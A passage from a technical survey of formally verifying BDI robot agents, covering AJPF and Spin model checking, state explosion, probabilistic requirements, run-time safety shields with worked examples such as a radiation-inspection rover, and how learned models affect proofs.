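With two tasks, AJPF checked each property in under a minute, exploring 1,192 states. With three, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. They had let the environment return any result for any comparison, including circular ones in which t₁ beats t₂, t₂ beats t₃ and t₃ beats t₁. The program then selects nothing because no task is best. The comparative properties all still hold, since each applies only when the robot has selected something. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the program eventually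 selects a task, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample. Once they ruled out circular comparisons, which they justified with an informal argument about distances, AJPF proved this property as well. The three properties then took between 64 and 76 hours each, with 1.7 million states.

### Is it enough for stakeholders to approve the values?

All of these proofs take the ranking as given. Dennis and Fisher argue that following an explicit ranking does not by definition make a program right, even if the people affected have inspected and approved the ranking. They cite an example from their own work, a smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire.

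The home used the principle of double effect, which allows an action to have bad side effects but forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because of the electricity used. At night, people need the lights on to see their way out and reach safety. Since having the lights on counted as slightly bad and was also a means to safety, the program ruled out switching them on to get people out.

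Every entry in that model looks reasonable, and a stakeholder would probably have approved it. The mistake was found only when someone worked out what the entries implied together, and even then the developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect rather than part of the escape.

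They conclude that there are two categories of property to check.

- **The reasoning mechanism is correct.** The agent always selects the least unethical option according to its theory. The formulas for the consequence engine and for Asimov's laws belong here.
- **The rules are the right ones.** In particular scenarios where people know the correct answer, the agent gives it. Examples are that the home always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night, and that the aircraft lands on a road only if there is no empty field.

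The example is a convincing argument against having stakeholders approve only the rules. It is a weaker argument against letting stakeholders decide, because somebody still has to say that the home should evacuate. Checking scenarios lets stakeholders judge concrete cases instead of abstract values, and people are usually surer about concrete cases. Scenario checks help little with real dilemmas, because there is no agreed answer to check against.

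In her 2025 talk, Dennis added a kind of property about the general character of an agent's reasoning. One example is that the agent avoids fanaticism. An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right is fanatical if it follows an improbable theory because the stakes under that theory are enormous. Dennis also observed that the field has no standard properties or widely accepted benchmarks, which makes claims about ethical agents hard to compare.

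Other researchers keep the stakeholders at the centre but check what they write. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a process in which lawyers, ethicists, users and others write rules in restricted English, and automatic tools look for conflicts before anyone builds the agent. Two of their rules for a care robot are:

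- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

If someone falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. The tools can find an unsatisfiable prohibition like this before it is implemented. A tool that looks only for conflicts would not have caught the smart home's mistake, since the home's rules did not contradict each other. For such cases, Calinescu and colleagues also check whether the rules as a whole block something the system is supposed to do.

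### Who sets the ranking

In the aircraft work, the ranking came from the researchers, who developed the scenarios with a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Dennis and colleagues state that their agent is autonomous in choosing actions but not in choosing its ethical concerns. Drechsler and Plump's *Formal Raising* (2026), which uses essentially the same order on actions as the 2013 aircraft work, notes that a proof holds relative to the chosen ranking and the model of the world, and does not establish that the ethics are correct.

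In the 2013 paper's printed program for the brake failure, the ranks run in the opposite order from the text, so that damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft has rank 1. Under the rule that higher numbers are worse, the agent would steer at the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that it turned left, so this is presumably a misprint. But a proof that "the agent always selects the plan with the least serious violations" would also succeed with the reversed ranks if the checker used them to decide how serious each violation is. A formula that names the concerns would expose the error, provided its writer did not copy their order from the program.

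The ranking of options depends on distance thresholds as well as the list of priorities. Bremner and colleagues treat two tasks as equally safe if both keep the human beyond a threshold distance from danger, and they point out that a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more inclined to protect itself. In most of their experiments the thresholds were 1.5 metres. When they lowered the thresholds to 1 metre and added a rule favouring longer waiting times, but kept the same priorities among Asimov's three laws, the robot intercepted the human much closer to the danger.

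Under Drechsler and Plump's example ranking, their program would let a person die rather than save them by a discriminatory criterion, which few people would accept. Protection of life has the highest priority, 100, but non-discrimination is a "hard" rule, and the program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule whenever some alternative breaks none. They present the ranking only as an illustration, and writing it down makes such a consequence easy to find. However, the program could still be proved to follow its ranking.

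When several groups have a say, someone also has to combine their rankings. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) describes an agent that settles conflicts among its stakeholders' norms by formal argument, but it takes the order of their values as given and leaves how to choose it as an open challenge. Kolker and colleagues let stakeholders rank whole moral theories and allow ties. The aircraft's order is similarly incomplete where two contexts overlap. If one context ranks only concerns A and B, and the other ranks only A and C, the agent cannot tell whether violating B is worse than violating C.

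Drechsler and Plump's program reports a tie instead of breaking it arbitrarily, so that it can ask a person or request another rule. A care robot with a minute to spare can do that, but the aircraft without brakes needs a tie-breaker chosen in advance.

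## Proving the property for every run of the program

Even the small household robot has infinitely many possible runs, because a run never ends and a visitor can walk in during any cycle. No tool could therefore prove that something never happens by checking the runs one at a time. A proof is possible when the program and its verification environment together have finitely many states. Every run is then a path through one finite graph, which a model checker can search completely.

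### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

Suppose the robot has three states. M means it intends to mop the hall, and P means it believes a person is there. Suppose also that people come in only while the robot is mopping, which keeps the graph small.

| State | What is happening | M | P | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | The robot is waiting | no | no | s0, s1 |
| s1 | The robot is mopping an empty hall | yes | no | s0, s2 |
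| s2 | Someone has come in, and the robot carries on | yes | yes | s0 |

The requirement is □¬(M ∧ P). The checker looks for a run that breaks it.

1. It negates the formula. The result, ◇(M ∧ P), is true of exactly those runs that break the requirement.
2. It turns the negation into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run one state at a time. This one has two states of its own, *watching* and *caught*. It starts in *watching*, moves to *caught* when it reads a state in which M and P are both true, and stays there. An automaton of this type, called a Büchi automaton, accepts a run if it is in an accepting state infinitely often. The accepting state here is *caught*.
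3. It explores the program and the automaton together, as pairs. The search starts at (s0, watching) and goes on to (s1, watching). One step from there leads back to (s0, watching), which the checker has already visited and does not explore again. The other leads to (s2, caught).
4. It reports the result. The automaton never leaves *caught*, so the checker returns the run s0, s1, s2 as a counterexample.

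Now suppose the programmer makes the robot drop its intention when someone comes in, so that M is false at s2. The search reaches three pairs, (s0, watching), (s1, watching) and (s2, watching), and every further step leads back to one of them. Since *caught* never appears, this proves that no run of any length breaks the requirement.

To show that a liveness property fails, the checker has to find a loop. The formula □(M → ◇¬M) means that the robot never keeps the intention to mop forever. Its negation simplifies to ◇□M, "from some point on, M is always true". In the original table, no loop stays within s1 and s2, so the property holds. If the visitor might never leave, s2 can also follow itself, and the checker returns the run s0, s1, s2, s2, s2 and so on.

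The size of the search depends on the formula as well as the program, since a more complicated formula usually needs a larger automaton. Dennis and colleagues measured this on a program in which three agents bid for a task. The search took 79 states for a formula of the form ◇(… ∨ …) and 294 for one of the form □(… → ◇(… ∨ …)).

### Running the agent's own code

AJPF builds the program's graph automatically by running the program inside Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java. JPF has its own version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. JPF saves a return point wherever the program could continue in more than one way, for example with different percepts. When one continuation ends or reaches a state that JPF has already visited, JPF goes back to the last return point and runs another. JPF can run a BDI interpreter written in Java like any other Java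 program, so it executes the interpreter and the agent's plans together.

Each state that JPF visits contains the full memory of a Java program. Dennis, Fisher and Webster write in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that the search for a counterexample uses only the much smaller graph of labelled states, and that it runs on the ordinary Java virtual machine, which is much faster than JPF's.

The search can fail to recognise a state that has occurred before. If the interpreter counts its reasoning cycles, for example, no two states are ever identical, so the search never detects a loop. The developers of AJPF therefore mark such counters as data for JPF to ignore. They also have JPF treat some sections of code, such as the code that starts the agents, as single steps, because it would otherwise repeat them in every possible order.

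The proof is about the deployed code, so Dennis and colleagues expect it to be more valuable to a certification authority than a proof about an idealised model. The check happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down. In 2025, Benjumea and colleagues gave Gwendolen's built-in link to AJPF as a main reason for choosing it for their inspection robot, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still recommends using the two together in 2026.

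AJPF can also check agents written in languages other than Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues used its toolkit for building interpreters to write one for SAAPL in about a week and one for GOAL in about two. They could then check a program in which agents written in all three languages worked together. However, an agent's usual interpreter is often different software from the AJPF version, so the proof covers the deployed robot only if the robot also runs the AJPF version.

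The proof also relies on AJPF being correct. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that its LTL algorithm has had much less scrutiny than those of older model checkers.

### Checking a translation of the program

AJPF's main drawback is that it is slow. Before it existed, Bordini and colleagues had translated AgentSpeak programs into the input language of the Spin model checker. One of their examples was the pair of robots that collect and burn garbage. Dennis and colleagues rewrote that program in Gwendolen and checked the same property with AJPF.

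| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak program translated for Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak program translated for JPF | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| Gwendolen program in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

Spin covered about 5,000 states per second, whereas AJPF took more than a second per state. JPF executes a great many Java instructions for each step of the agent. The figures date from 2011 and earlier, and JPF changed considerably between the second row and the third, but the gap between Spin and the others is far too large for those changes to explain.

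This faster proof applies to the translated program. If the translator treats a plan's guard differently from the real interpreter, Spin may prove something that is false of the robot. Each agent language also needs its own translator, and Dennis and colleagues call writing one tedious and error-prone. They add that the translated models were very hard to understand, which makes such errors harder to notice.

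CAN-verify, a tool by Xu and colleagues, translates programs in the language CAN into bigraphs. A bigraph is a diagram of nested and linked parts, which here represent the agent's beliefs, plans and intentions. The rules of CAN become rules for rewriting one bigraph into another. BigraphER applies these rules in every possible way, labels each resulting state by matching patterns against it, and passes the graph of states to the model checker PRISM. The result covers every choice that the definition of CAN allows, so it applies to any interpreter that follows the definition, but not to one with a bug.

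CAN-verify is meant for programmers who don't know temporal logic. It always checks whether a task succeeds or fails on some or all runs, and users can add requirements in a fixed form of English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds". The available forms state that certain beliefs hold together at some point, on every run or on at least one. Neither form can say "never" directly, but a user can ask whether a dangerous combination of beliefs holds at some point on at least one run, and a "no" shows that it never occurs. The forms cover only beliefs, so to check a rule about intentions, the programmer would have to record the intention as a belief, as with `crossing` in the warehouse robot.

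A similar approach uses Maude, a language based on term rewriting. A researcher writes the rules of the agent language in Maude, and Maude's own LTL model checker explores the states they produce. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison in which AJPF was about as fast as a Maude-based system. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) adds vGOAL to the languages that have a model checker.

### Proof assistants

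A model checker needs a finite graph, so it can verify the cleaning robot in a house with three or four rooms, but not in houses with every possible number of rooms. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a single proof can cover all these houses. A person states the theorem and the main steps of its proof, and the software checks that each step follows from the previous ones.

The usual way to prove a safety property is induction, using a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the repaired three-state robot, the condition ¬(M ∧ P) is true at s0. Only adopting the intention to mop or noticing a person could make it false. The robot adopts the intention only when it believes the hall is empty, and it drops the intention when it notices someone. The same argument applies to each room, however many there are.

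It is hard to find a condition that every step preserves. The desired property is often too weak by itself, so one has to prove a stronger one that describes, for example, which beliefs can accompany a half-finished plan. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues chose model checking over theorem proving partly because theorem proving usually required an expert and was only partly automatic. Of these reasons, the need for an expert is the most likely to be out of date.

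Xu and colleagues mention that Jensen has applied the proof assistant Isabelle to BDI programs. Such a proof requires someone to first define the agent language in Isabelle and express the program in those terms, so the result depends on a translation, as it does with Spin.

### Why the number of states explodes

If an agent has n independent yes-or-no percepts, it can receive any of 2ⁿ inputs in each cycle. Ten percepts give 1,024 inputs and twenty give 1,048,576. Over k cycles there are 2ⁿᵏ possible input sequences, so ten percepts give more than a billion sequences in three cycles.

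A checker can merge sequences that leave the agent in the same state, so it does not have to follow each one separately. Almost all sequences merge if the agent reacts only to its latest percepts, but most BDI agents remember a good deal of what they have seen, so far fewer merge.

AJPF took about 1.4 seconds per state in the garbage example. At that speed, it would need 23 minutes to explore 1,024 inputs from a single state if each input led to a new state. For twenty percepts, it would need more than two weeks.

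Adding agents has a similar effect, since each agent can be in any of its states whatever states the others are in. Dennis and colleagues added bidders one at a time to their task-allocation and auction programs, and the number of states grew exponentially. None of these programs had more than a few agents.

### What the remedies save

JPF already uses one remedy, partial-order reduction. If two agents each take a step that cannot affect the other, the order of the steps does not matter, so JPF checks only one order.

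Slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect whether the formula holds. If the household robot also waters plants, a check of the mopping rule might leave out the watering plans. This is valid only if those plans can't influence mopping indirectly, for example by wetting the floor. Dennis and colleagues had helped adapt slicing to agent programs in 2009 but had not built it into AJPF.

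Restricting the verification environment can save far more time. Allowing only one broken thruster, with added assumptions about repairs, cut the satellite check from 79 minutes to 9, but the result no longer covers a satellite with two broken thrusters.

Exporting the graph is another way to save time, and it keeps the coverage. AJPF runs the program once and writes out the labelled graph, and a faster model checker then checks the property on that graph. Dennis and colleagues tested this on an agent that leads four satellites. The basic formula was □¬B(lead, bad), which means "the leader never believes that something bad has happened". They lengthened it by adding assumptions, such as that a satellite that has been told its position eventually holds it.

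| Formula | AJPF alone | AJPF building the graph | Spin checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| Assumption about one satellite | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| About two | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| About three | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| About four | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| About four, and about the formation | ran out of stack memory | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

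For a single formula, exporting saves almost no time, because running the program takes nearly all of it. Exporting saves time when several formulas can use the same graph. Checking the first five formulas separately in AJPF takes about 80 minutes. The graph for the fifth contains all the labels that the other four need, so building it once and checking all five in Spin should take about 23 minutes. Only Spin could check the last formula, because AJPF failed while constructing the automaton.

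Exporting also has drawbacks. AJPF can normally stop exploring a path once it has determined whether the formula holds there, but an exported graph for general use has to be complete. Slicing becomes harder for the same reason. Engineers would also have to show that two tools are trustworthy instead of one for certification, which can be expensive.

### A robotic assistant in a real house

A verification environment can also be too simple, but making it more realistic has a drawback. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2016) measured that drawback for Care-O-bot, a commercial home robot with an arm and a tray. The robot worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house with more than 50 sensors. A database of 31 rules, each with a condition and a list of actions, controlled its decisions.

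Webster and colleagues rewrote the rules in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, and an existing tool translated the result for Spin. The proofs therefore concern a model of the robot's rules. Unlike PSL, this translation allows beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and two of the four properties use them:

1. If the robot believes that the person believes they have sent it to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is in the kitchen.
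2. The same holds for the living-room sofa.
3. If someone has sat on the sofa for at least an hour with the television on, and the robot believes it has not yet asked whether they want to watch together, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks.
4. If it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the person's medicine is due.

All four are response requirements, not requirements that something never happen. The last is meant to make the robot remind the person to take the medicine, but a robot that believed the medicine was due and said nothing would still satisfy it.

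In the original model, the day runs from noon to 9 p.m., and every hour the resident does one of six things, such as going to the kitchen, sending the robot there or doing nothing. Webster and colleagues wanted a more realistic model, so they recorded a person who lived in the house for about four and a half days. They used the log of 569 entries to refine the model in three ways.

- **Replay.** The simulated resident does exactly what the log records, at the same times. The full log was too large for Spin, so they used the first 21 hours.
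- **Free choice.** The resident can choose any of 26 activities, most of them from the log, in any order.
- **Overlapping activities.** The log showed that people do several things at once, such as sitting in the dining area, eating and taking medicine. The resident can now choose any of the 133 combinations that occurred in the log.

| Model of the resident | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
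| Original, six options | 302,160 to 576,317 | 9.7 to 18.0 s |
| Replay | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3.3 to 8.4 s |
| Free choice of 26 activities | 1,122,836 to 1,300,161 | 104 to 111 s |
| Free choice of 133 combinations | 4,248,201 to 4,587,998 | 848 to 872 s |

All four properties held in all four models. The refinements changed only the computational effort required for the proof, which varied by a factor of more than 250 across the checks.

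Webster and colleagues conclude that each model gives some assurance and that together they give more. This is reasonable, but the models do not contribute equally. The replay covers only one sequence of the resident's behaviour, so it is closer to a test than to a proof about every run. It mainly lets engineers compare the model with what the real robot did during the same hours.

The overlapping model shows how data can limit state explosion. The 22 activities taken from the log could combine in more than four million ways, but the model includes only the 133 combinations that one person produced in a few days. It therefore leaves out any unusual behaviour that this person did not show, and a robot's rules are most likely to fail when behaviour is unusual. The original model also left out some behaviour, because its simulated resident always accepted the robot's offer to watch television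 together.

Another check of Care-O-bot did produce a counterexample. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon describes a model of the robot's 31 default behaviours for the model checker NuSMV, with 130,593 reachable states. One property required that if the fridge door had been left open and the robot had not yet told anyone, it would eventually go to the living room and announce it. NuSMV found this false in 11 seconds, probably because behaviours with a higher priority can keep going first. The property became true when Dixon and her collaborators added the condition that the robot's scheduler had already selected the fridge behaviour. They also found a small bug, a wrongly set flag, by reading the rules. The properties they checked were mainly about how the robot schedules its behaviours, and Dixon notes that properties based on the robot's requirements would be better.

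### From "never" to "with probability at most p"

A property that says something bad never happens is false if even one possible run is bad, however unlikely that run is. If a sensor sometimes misses people, no program that relies on it can guarantee that nobody is ever hit. One can instead require that the probability of a bad run be at most p, written P≤p[◇bad]. The model checker then needs a probability for each branch in the graph and calculates the total probability of the bad runs by solving equations.

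In the original three-state robot, suppose that someone comes in during a mopping job with probability 0.1, and that the robot always starts another job sooner or later. Let x₀ and x₁ be the probabilities of ever reaching the bad state s2 from s0 and s1. Every run from s0 eventually gets to s1, so x₀ = x₁. From s1, the run goes to s2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to s0, so

x₁ = 0.1 + 0.9x₀

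The only solution is x₀ = x₁ = 1, so the robot is certain to break the rule eventually. This would be true even if the chance per job were one in a million. The probability of a violation therefore usually needs a time limit, unlike the claim that a violation never happens. Over ten jobs, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. PRISM's formula language has a version of "until" with a maximum number of steps for this purpose.

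Sometimes the probabilities are unknown, such as how often visitors will walk in. The model can then be a Markov decision process, in which some branches have probabilities and others are open choices. A bound has to hold however the open choices turn out, so the checker calculates the worst case. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) also defines the reverse problem, strategy synthesis, in which the tool searches for choices that meet the bound.

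#### The same agent under both kinds of requirement

Dennis and colleagues extended AJPF to export graphs with probabilities to PRISM. The programmer lists the possible outcomes of each random event, with their probabilities, in the verification environment. AJPF then explores every outcome and labels each branch with its probability. In the grid experiment, the probability that the second human falls came from such an exported model.

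Their first example was an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a possible collision with probability 0.9. AJPF alone checked a formula about belief, that if the agent believes there will be a collision, it eventually takes evasive action. PRISM calculated the probability of a formula about the environment:

P=?[□(P(collision) → ◇A(ua, evade))]

The outer P=? stands for the probability to be computed, and the inner P is PSL's percept operator, which is true if a collision is coming, whether or not the radar has detected it. The computed probability was 0.9. The agent decides correctly on every run, and the remaining 10% risk comes entirely from the radar.

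This result is only the number that Dennis and colleagues had put in, as they intended, because they were testing the translation. It also depends on the simulated flight having one encounter, and would be 0.81 with two independent encounters. Larger programs, with two agents and at least 22 plans, had up to 408 states. AJPF took at most 19 seconds to build each graph, and PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check it. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* goes further and generates the whole PRISM model, including the environment, from the agent program.

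Probabilities are more informative when several parts can fail. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) examines BERT 2, a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The model, once revised to match the experiments more closely, gave a 90.0% chance of a successful handover. Adding the possibility that the gripper fails reduced this to 88.2%, and a further change to the start of the arm's movement reduced it to 88.0%. In the Care-O-bot study, by contrast, a more realistic model did not change the result.

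Small changes like these matter when a requirement has a threshold. *Marimba* (2015) presents a tool for checking models estimated from observations. One of its requirements is that BERT 2 release the object with probability at least 0.9 when the user grabs it. The model's probabilities came from 50 handover experiments. If the whole handover had to meet the same threshold, the model that gave 90.0% would pass and the two later versions would fail. But 50 trials are too few to distinguish 90% from 88%, a difference of one handover.

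#### When a probability is the better requirement

A probability suits risks that the program cannot remove, such as missed detections, slipping grippers and lost messages. It also lets engineers compare two designs that both violate a "never" property, and decide whether a second sensor is worth its cost. But it requires trustworthy numbers, and it helps less with repairs. A run that violates a "never" property shows what went wrong, whereas a probability that is too high may come from thousands of runs that each contribute a little.

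For the agent's own decisions, requiring that an error never happen is usually better than bounding its probability. Suppose a warehouse robot has a faulty plan that makes it drive at a person it has seen, but only after a rare sequence of percepts. If the sequence is rare enough, the robot satisfies any reasonable bound on the probability of harm. The bound allows this fault just as it allows a missed detection, even though a programmer could remove the fault by changing one guard. An engineer can avoid this problem by requiring that the robot never start a drive while it believes someone is in the aisle, and also that the probability of driving into an occupied aisle stay below p over a stated number of deliveries.

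## Enforcing the property while the agent runs

A model checker runs before the robot starts and covers only what the verification environment can produce. A monitor is a program that checks a single run against a formula during that run. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) compares the two approaches for agents written in the language GOAL. Its static check generates every state in advance, while its proposed run-time check generates only the next one. The run-time check therefore avoids state explosion and can use real sensor readings, but it does not verify runs that have not happened.

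### What a monitor can report

The two-state automaton that a model checker builds for □¬(M ∧ P) also works as a monitor. It reads the robot's states one at a time and reports a violation when it reaches *caught*. The states up to that point form a bad prefix, so no later state can change the verdict. An "eventually" property has no bad prefix, so a monitor can never report that it has failed.

| Requirement | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report success? |
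|---|---|---|
| □¬hit, "never hit anyone" | Yes, at the first hit | No, because a hit may still come |
| ◇stopped, "eventually stop" | No, because the robot may still stop | Yes, when the robot stops |
| □(at_risk → ◇stopped), "after every alarm, eventually stop" | No, because the robot may still stop | No, because another alarm may come |

To monitor the last requirement, an engineer has to add a deadline or decide when the run counts as finished.

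To prevent a collision rather than only report it, the monitor has to check each step before the agent takes it and block the step if adding it to the run so far would produce a bad prefix. Engineers call this run-time enforcement. It works only for steps that the agent controls, such as a robot's driving, and not for events such as a visitor walking in.

### Safety shields

A safety shield is a monitor that is attached to a plan and blocks steps that would break a formula. Ferrando and Cardoso (2022) outlined the idea for AgentSpeak in *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents*, and their longer paper, *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023), added some experiments and a way to undo steps. The programmer writes the formula as a label on the plan. When the agent selects that plan, it attaches the shield to the resulting intention and removes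 the shield when the plan ends.

The shield keeps a record of events since the plan began. An event is an action or the addition or deletion of a belief. Write σ for the record, φ for the formula and c for the next step. The agent may execute c only if σ followed by c does not violate φ, and c then joins the record. In the prototype, a program inserts these checks by rewriting the plan, so a plan with two steps becomes

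```
+!g : {guard} ← add_shield(φ);
                update_shields(c1); c1;
                update_shields(c2); c2;
                remove_shield(φ)
```

If the next step would violate φ, the check fails, and the agent does three things.

1. It blocks the step and abandons the plan.
2. It undoes what the plan has done so far, by going backwards through the record and performing the opposite of each event. The opposite of adding a belief is deleting it. For actions, the developer has to supply a list of opposites.
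3. It tries the same goal again, leaving out any plan it has already tried at that point in the intention. If no plan remains, the goal fails, and the agent falls back on the developer's own failure plan, if there is one.

A shield and a guard can contain similar conditions, but the interpreter evaluates a guard only before the plan starts, while the shield checks every step of the plan and its sub-plans. A shield's formula can also refer to actions and their order, as in "do not open the valve again after closing it", whereas a guard can refer only to current beliefs.

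However, a shield does not see everything the agent learns. It records only the events of its own intention, and a percept that changes the belief base from outside is not one of them. If someone walks into the aisle while the warehouse robot is lifting a pallet, a shield on the delivery plan will not register the new belief `human(aisle)`. The programmer would have to add steps that read the sensor and record the result, as in `look(aisle, X); +aisle(X); drive(aisle)`. The shield could then enforce

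□(+aisle(occupied) → (+aisle(empty) R ¬drive(aisle)))

which means that once the plan has recorded an occupied aisle, the robot does not drive until the plan has recorded an empty one.

### A rover that measures radiation on arrival

Ferrando and Cardoso's main example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste at two waypoints, wp1 and wp3. The short route between them goes through wp2 and the long one through wp4. In the notation used above, and leaving out some steps that update beliefs, the program is

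```
shield: □(+rad(low))
1.  +!inspect_plant : {B fast} ← !inspect(wp1); move_to(wp2, R2); +rad(R2);
                                 move_to(wp3, R3); +rad(R3); !inspect(wp3)
2.  +!inspect_plant : {true}   ← !inspect(wp1); move_to(wp4, R4); +rad(R4);
                                 move_to(wp3, R3); +rad(R3); !inspect(wp3)
```

The shield belongs to plan 1. The action `move_to` drives the rover to a waypoint and returns the radiation level there, which the next step stores as a belief.

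Ferrando and Cardoso explain the formula as "the perceived radiation level is always low". Read literally, the formula requires every event in the record to be the addition of `rad(low)`, so the first barrel inspection would violate it. To get the intended meaning, either the monitor has to ignore events unrelated to radiation or the formula has to be □¬(+rad(high)), "the rover never records a high level". Suppose the monitor uses the intended meaning, the owner wants a fast inspection, and the radiation at wp2 is high.

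1. The agent selects plan 1 and inspects the barrel at wp1.
2. The shield checks `move_to(wp2, R2)`. A move is not a radiation reading, so the shield allows it.
3. The rover drives to wp2, where its sensor returns "high".
4. The shield checks the next step, which is now `+rad(high)`. This step would violate the formula, so the shield blocks it and the plan fails.
5. The agent undoes the move by driving back to wp1.
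6. It tries the goal again, leaves out plan 1 and takes the long route.

The rover is already in the high-radiation area when the shield reacts, so the shield prevents the rover from recording the reading but not from being exposed. A formula about beliefs, such as □¬B(rover, rad(high)), would be true on this run because the shield kept the belief out of the belief base. The shield is still useful because it makes the rover turn back instead of continuing through wp2, as Ferrando and Cardoso intend.

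Blocking the belief leaves nothing in the rover's belief base to mark wp2 as dangerous after the rover has returned. The list of plans it has tried belongs to the current intention, so the next request for a fast inspection will send the rover into wp2 again. A developer could prevent this by having the agent record a belief such as `avoid(wp2)` when the shield reacts, and testing for that belief in the guard of plan 1.

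A formula that keeps the rover out of wp2 has to restrict the move itself, and it needs information that is available before the move. One such formula is

+safe(wp2) R ¬move_to(wp2)

or "do not move to wp2 before recording that it is safe". The shield would now block step 2. The difficulty is where `safe(wp2)` comes from. A fixed sensor at wp2 or another robot's survey could supply it, but a sensor that measures only the rover's own position cannot. The plan also has to look the information up in a step of its own, since the shield's record starts empty and does not include beliefs from before the plan began. If nobody can know the level in advance, the developer could divide the move into short stretches and make the rover turn back at a medium reading. This limits the dose rather than preventing it.

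Ferrando and Cardoso add a second shield to the sub-plan `inspect`, to test whether the rover's two kinds of sensor agree. Its formula is

(+rad(low) U inspect_barrel(_, ok)) ∨ (+rad(high) U inspect_barrel(_, leakage))

where the underscore stands for any waypoint. It is meant to say that a barrel is leaking if and only if radiation is high. In the printed program, though, `inspect` consists of the single step `inspect_barrel`, and the readings come from the plan above it. The record of the second shield therefore contains no readings. Since φ U ψ is true at once if ψ is true at once, the formula accepts either result whatever the radiation level. The developer would have to move the reading into the sub-plan or attach the formula to the main plan.

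### What shields cost and where they fail

Rewriting about 1,000 plans to include shields took less than half a second. Ferrando and Cardoso found that the run-time overhead was "not negligible" but grew linearly with the number of steps, because the monitor takes constant time per step. They measured this with dummy actions, so the figures do not show how much a shield would slow down a real robot, whose actions usually take much longer than a check.

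Nested shields add the most overhead, because at each step the agent has to update every shield that encloses that step. If ten plans form a chain in which each calls the next, and each has five steps and its own shield, the agent performs 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 275 updates for 50 steps. Ferrando and Cardoso think a developer is unlikely to shield every level.

The more serious problems arise after a block. Some actions cannot be undone, which Ferrando and Cardoso treat as a limit on retrying, since the agent may have fewer alternative plans left or none. That understates the problem for safety. Driving back to wp1 restores the rover's position but does not remove the radiation dose, and a robot cannot reverse an acid spill. Undoing an action can also be dangerous, because the way back may now be obstructed.

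An agent may also have no safe plan left. A shield only excludes options, so if wp4 is also contaminated and the developer has shielded plan 2 as well, the rover ends up back at wp1 with a failed goal. A failed goal is acceptable for an inspection robot but not for an aircraft without brakes. Before relying on a shield, a developer needs a failure plan that is safe to start from every point where the shield might intervene.

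Each shield checks only the steps of its own intention, not those of concurrent plans. If the rover also intends to collect a tool from wp2, the shield on the inspection plan will not stop that trip. The undoing step reverses only what the shielded plan did, so it may restore beliefs that no longer fit what the other intention has since done. A monitor for the whole agent would avoid the first problem but would need to observe every action. Yang and Holvoet propose one decision-making component for an entire group of agents, and they expect it to become a bottleneck because it makes decisions one at a time.

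### When a learned model supplies beliefs, guards or plans

Most of the proofs described so far assume that programmers have written the plans in advance. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* surveys 98 papers that put learned models into BDI or similar agents. Of these, 81 use the models to represent beliefs, to plan, or both, and 50 use language models. Few papers address the steps that need formal checking, such as resolving conflicts between beliefs. According to the survey, this is partly because the models are black boxes, which makes them almost impossible to verify.

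How much of an earlier proof still holds depends on what the model replaces. If a neural network only supplies percepts from a fixed list, a proof about the agent's choices can still hold in full, provided that the verification environment included every combination of those percepts. Even if the network's percepts are wrong, the proof already covers them.

A learned guard causes a bigger problem for model checking. In NatBDI, a system that *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, developers write plans in a restricted form of English, and a language model decides whether a plan's guard follows from the agent's beliefs. A model checker could treat each decision as a free choice, but it would then have to explore runs in which the robot believes that someone is in the hall and the language model still accepts the guard "nobody is in the hall". Any property that depends on the guard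 would fail.

A generated plan changes the agent's program. If a proof shows that no plan in the library makes the robot drive at a person, that proof does not cover a plan that a language model writes later. Somebody has to check the new plan before it enters the library, or a monitor has to check its steps as the agent executes them. The 2025 survey recommends a general pattern in which a learned model proposes options and a symbolic procedure tests each one.

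One way to check a new plan before it enters the library is to run the model checker again. AJPF takes minutes or hours even for modest programs, so this is practical if a robot receives new plans overnight, but not if it is waiting in a corridor for one.

#### Deriving plans from a logical goal

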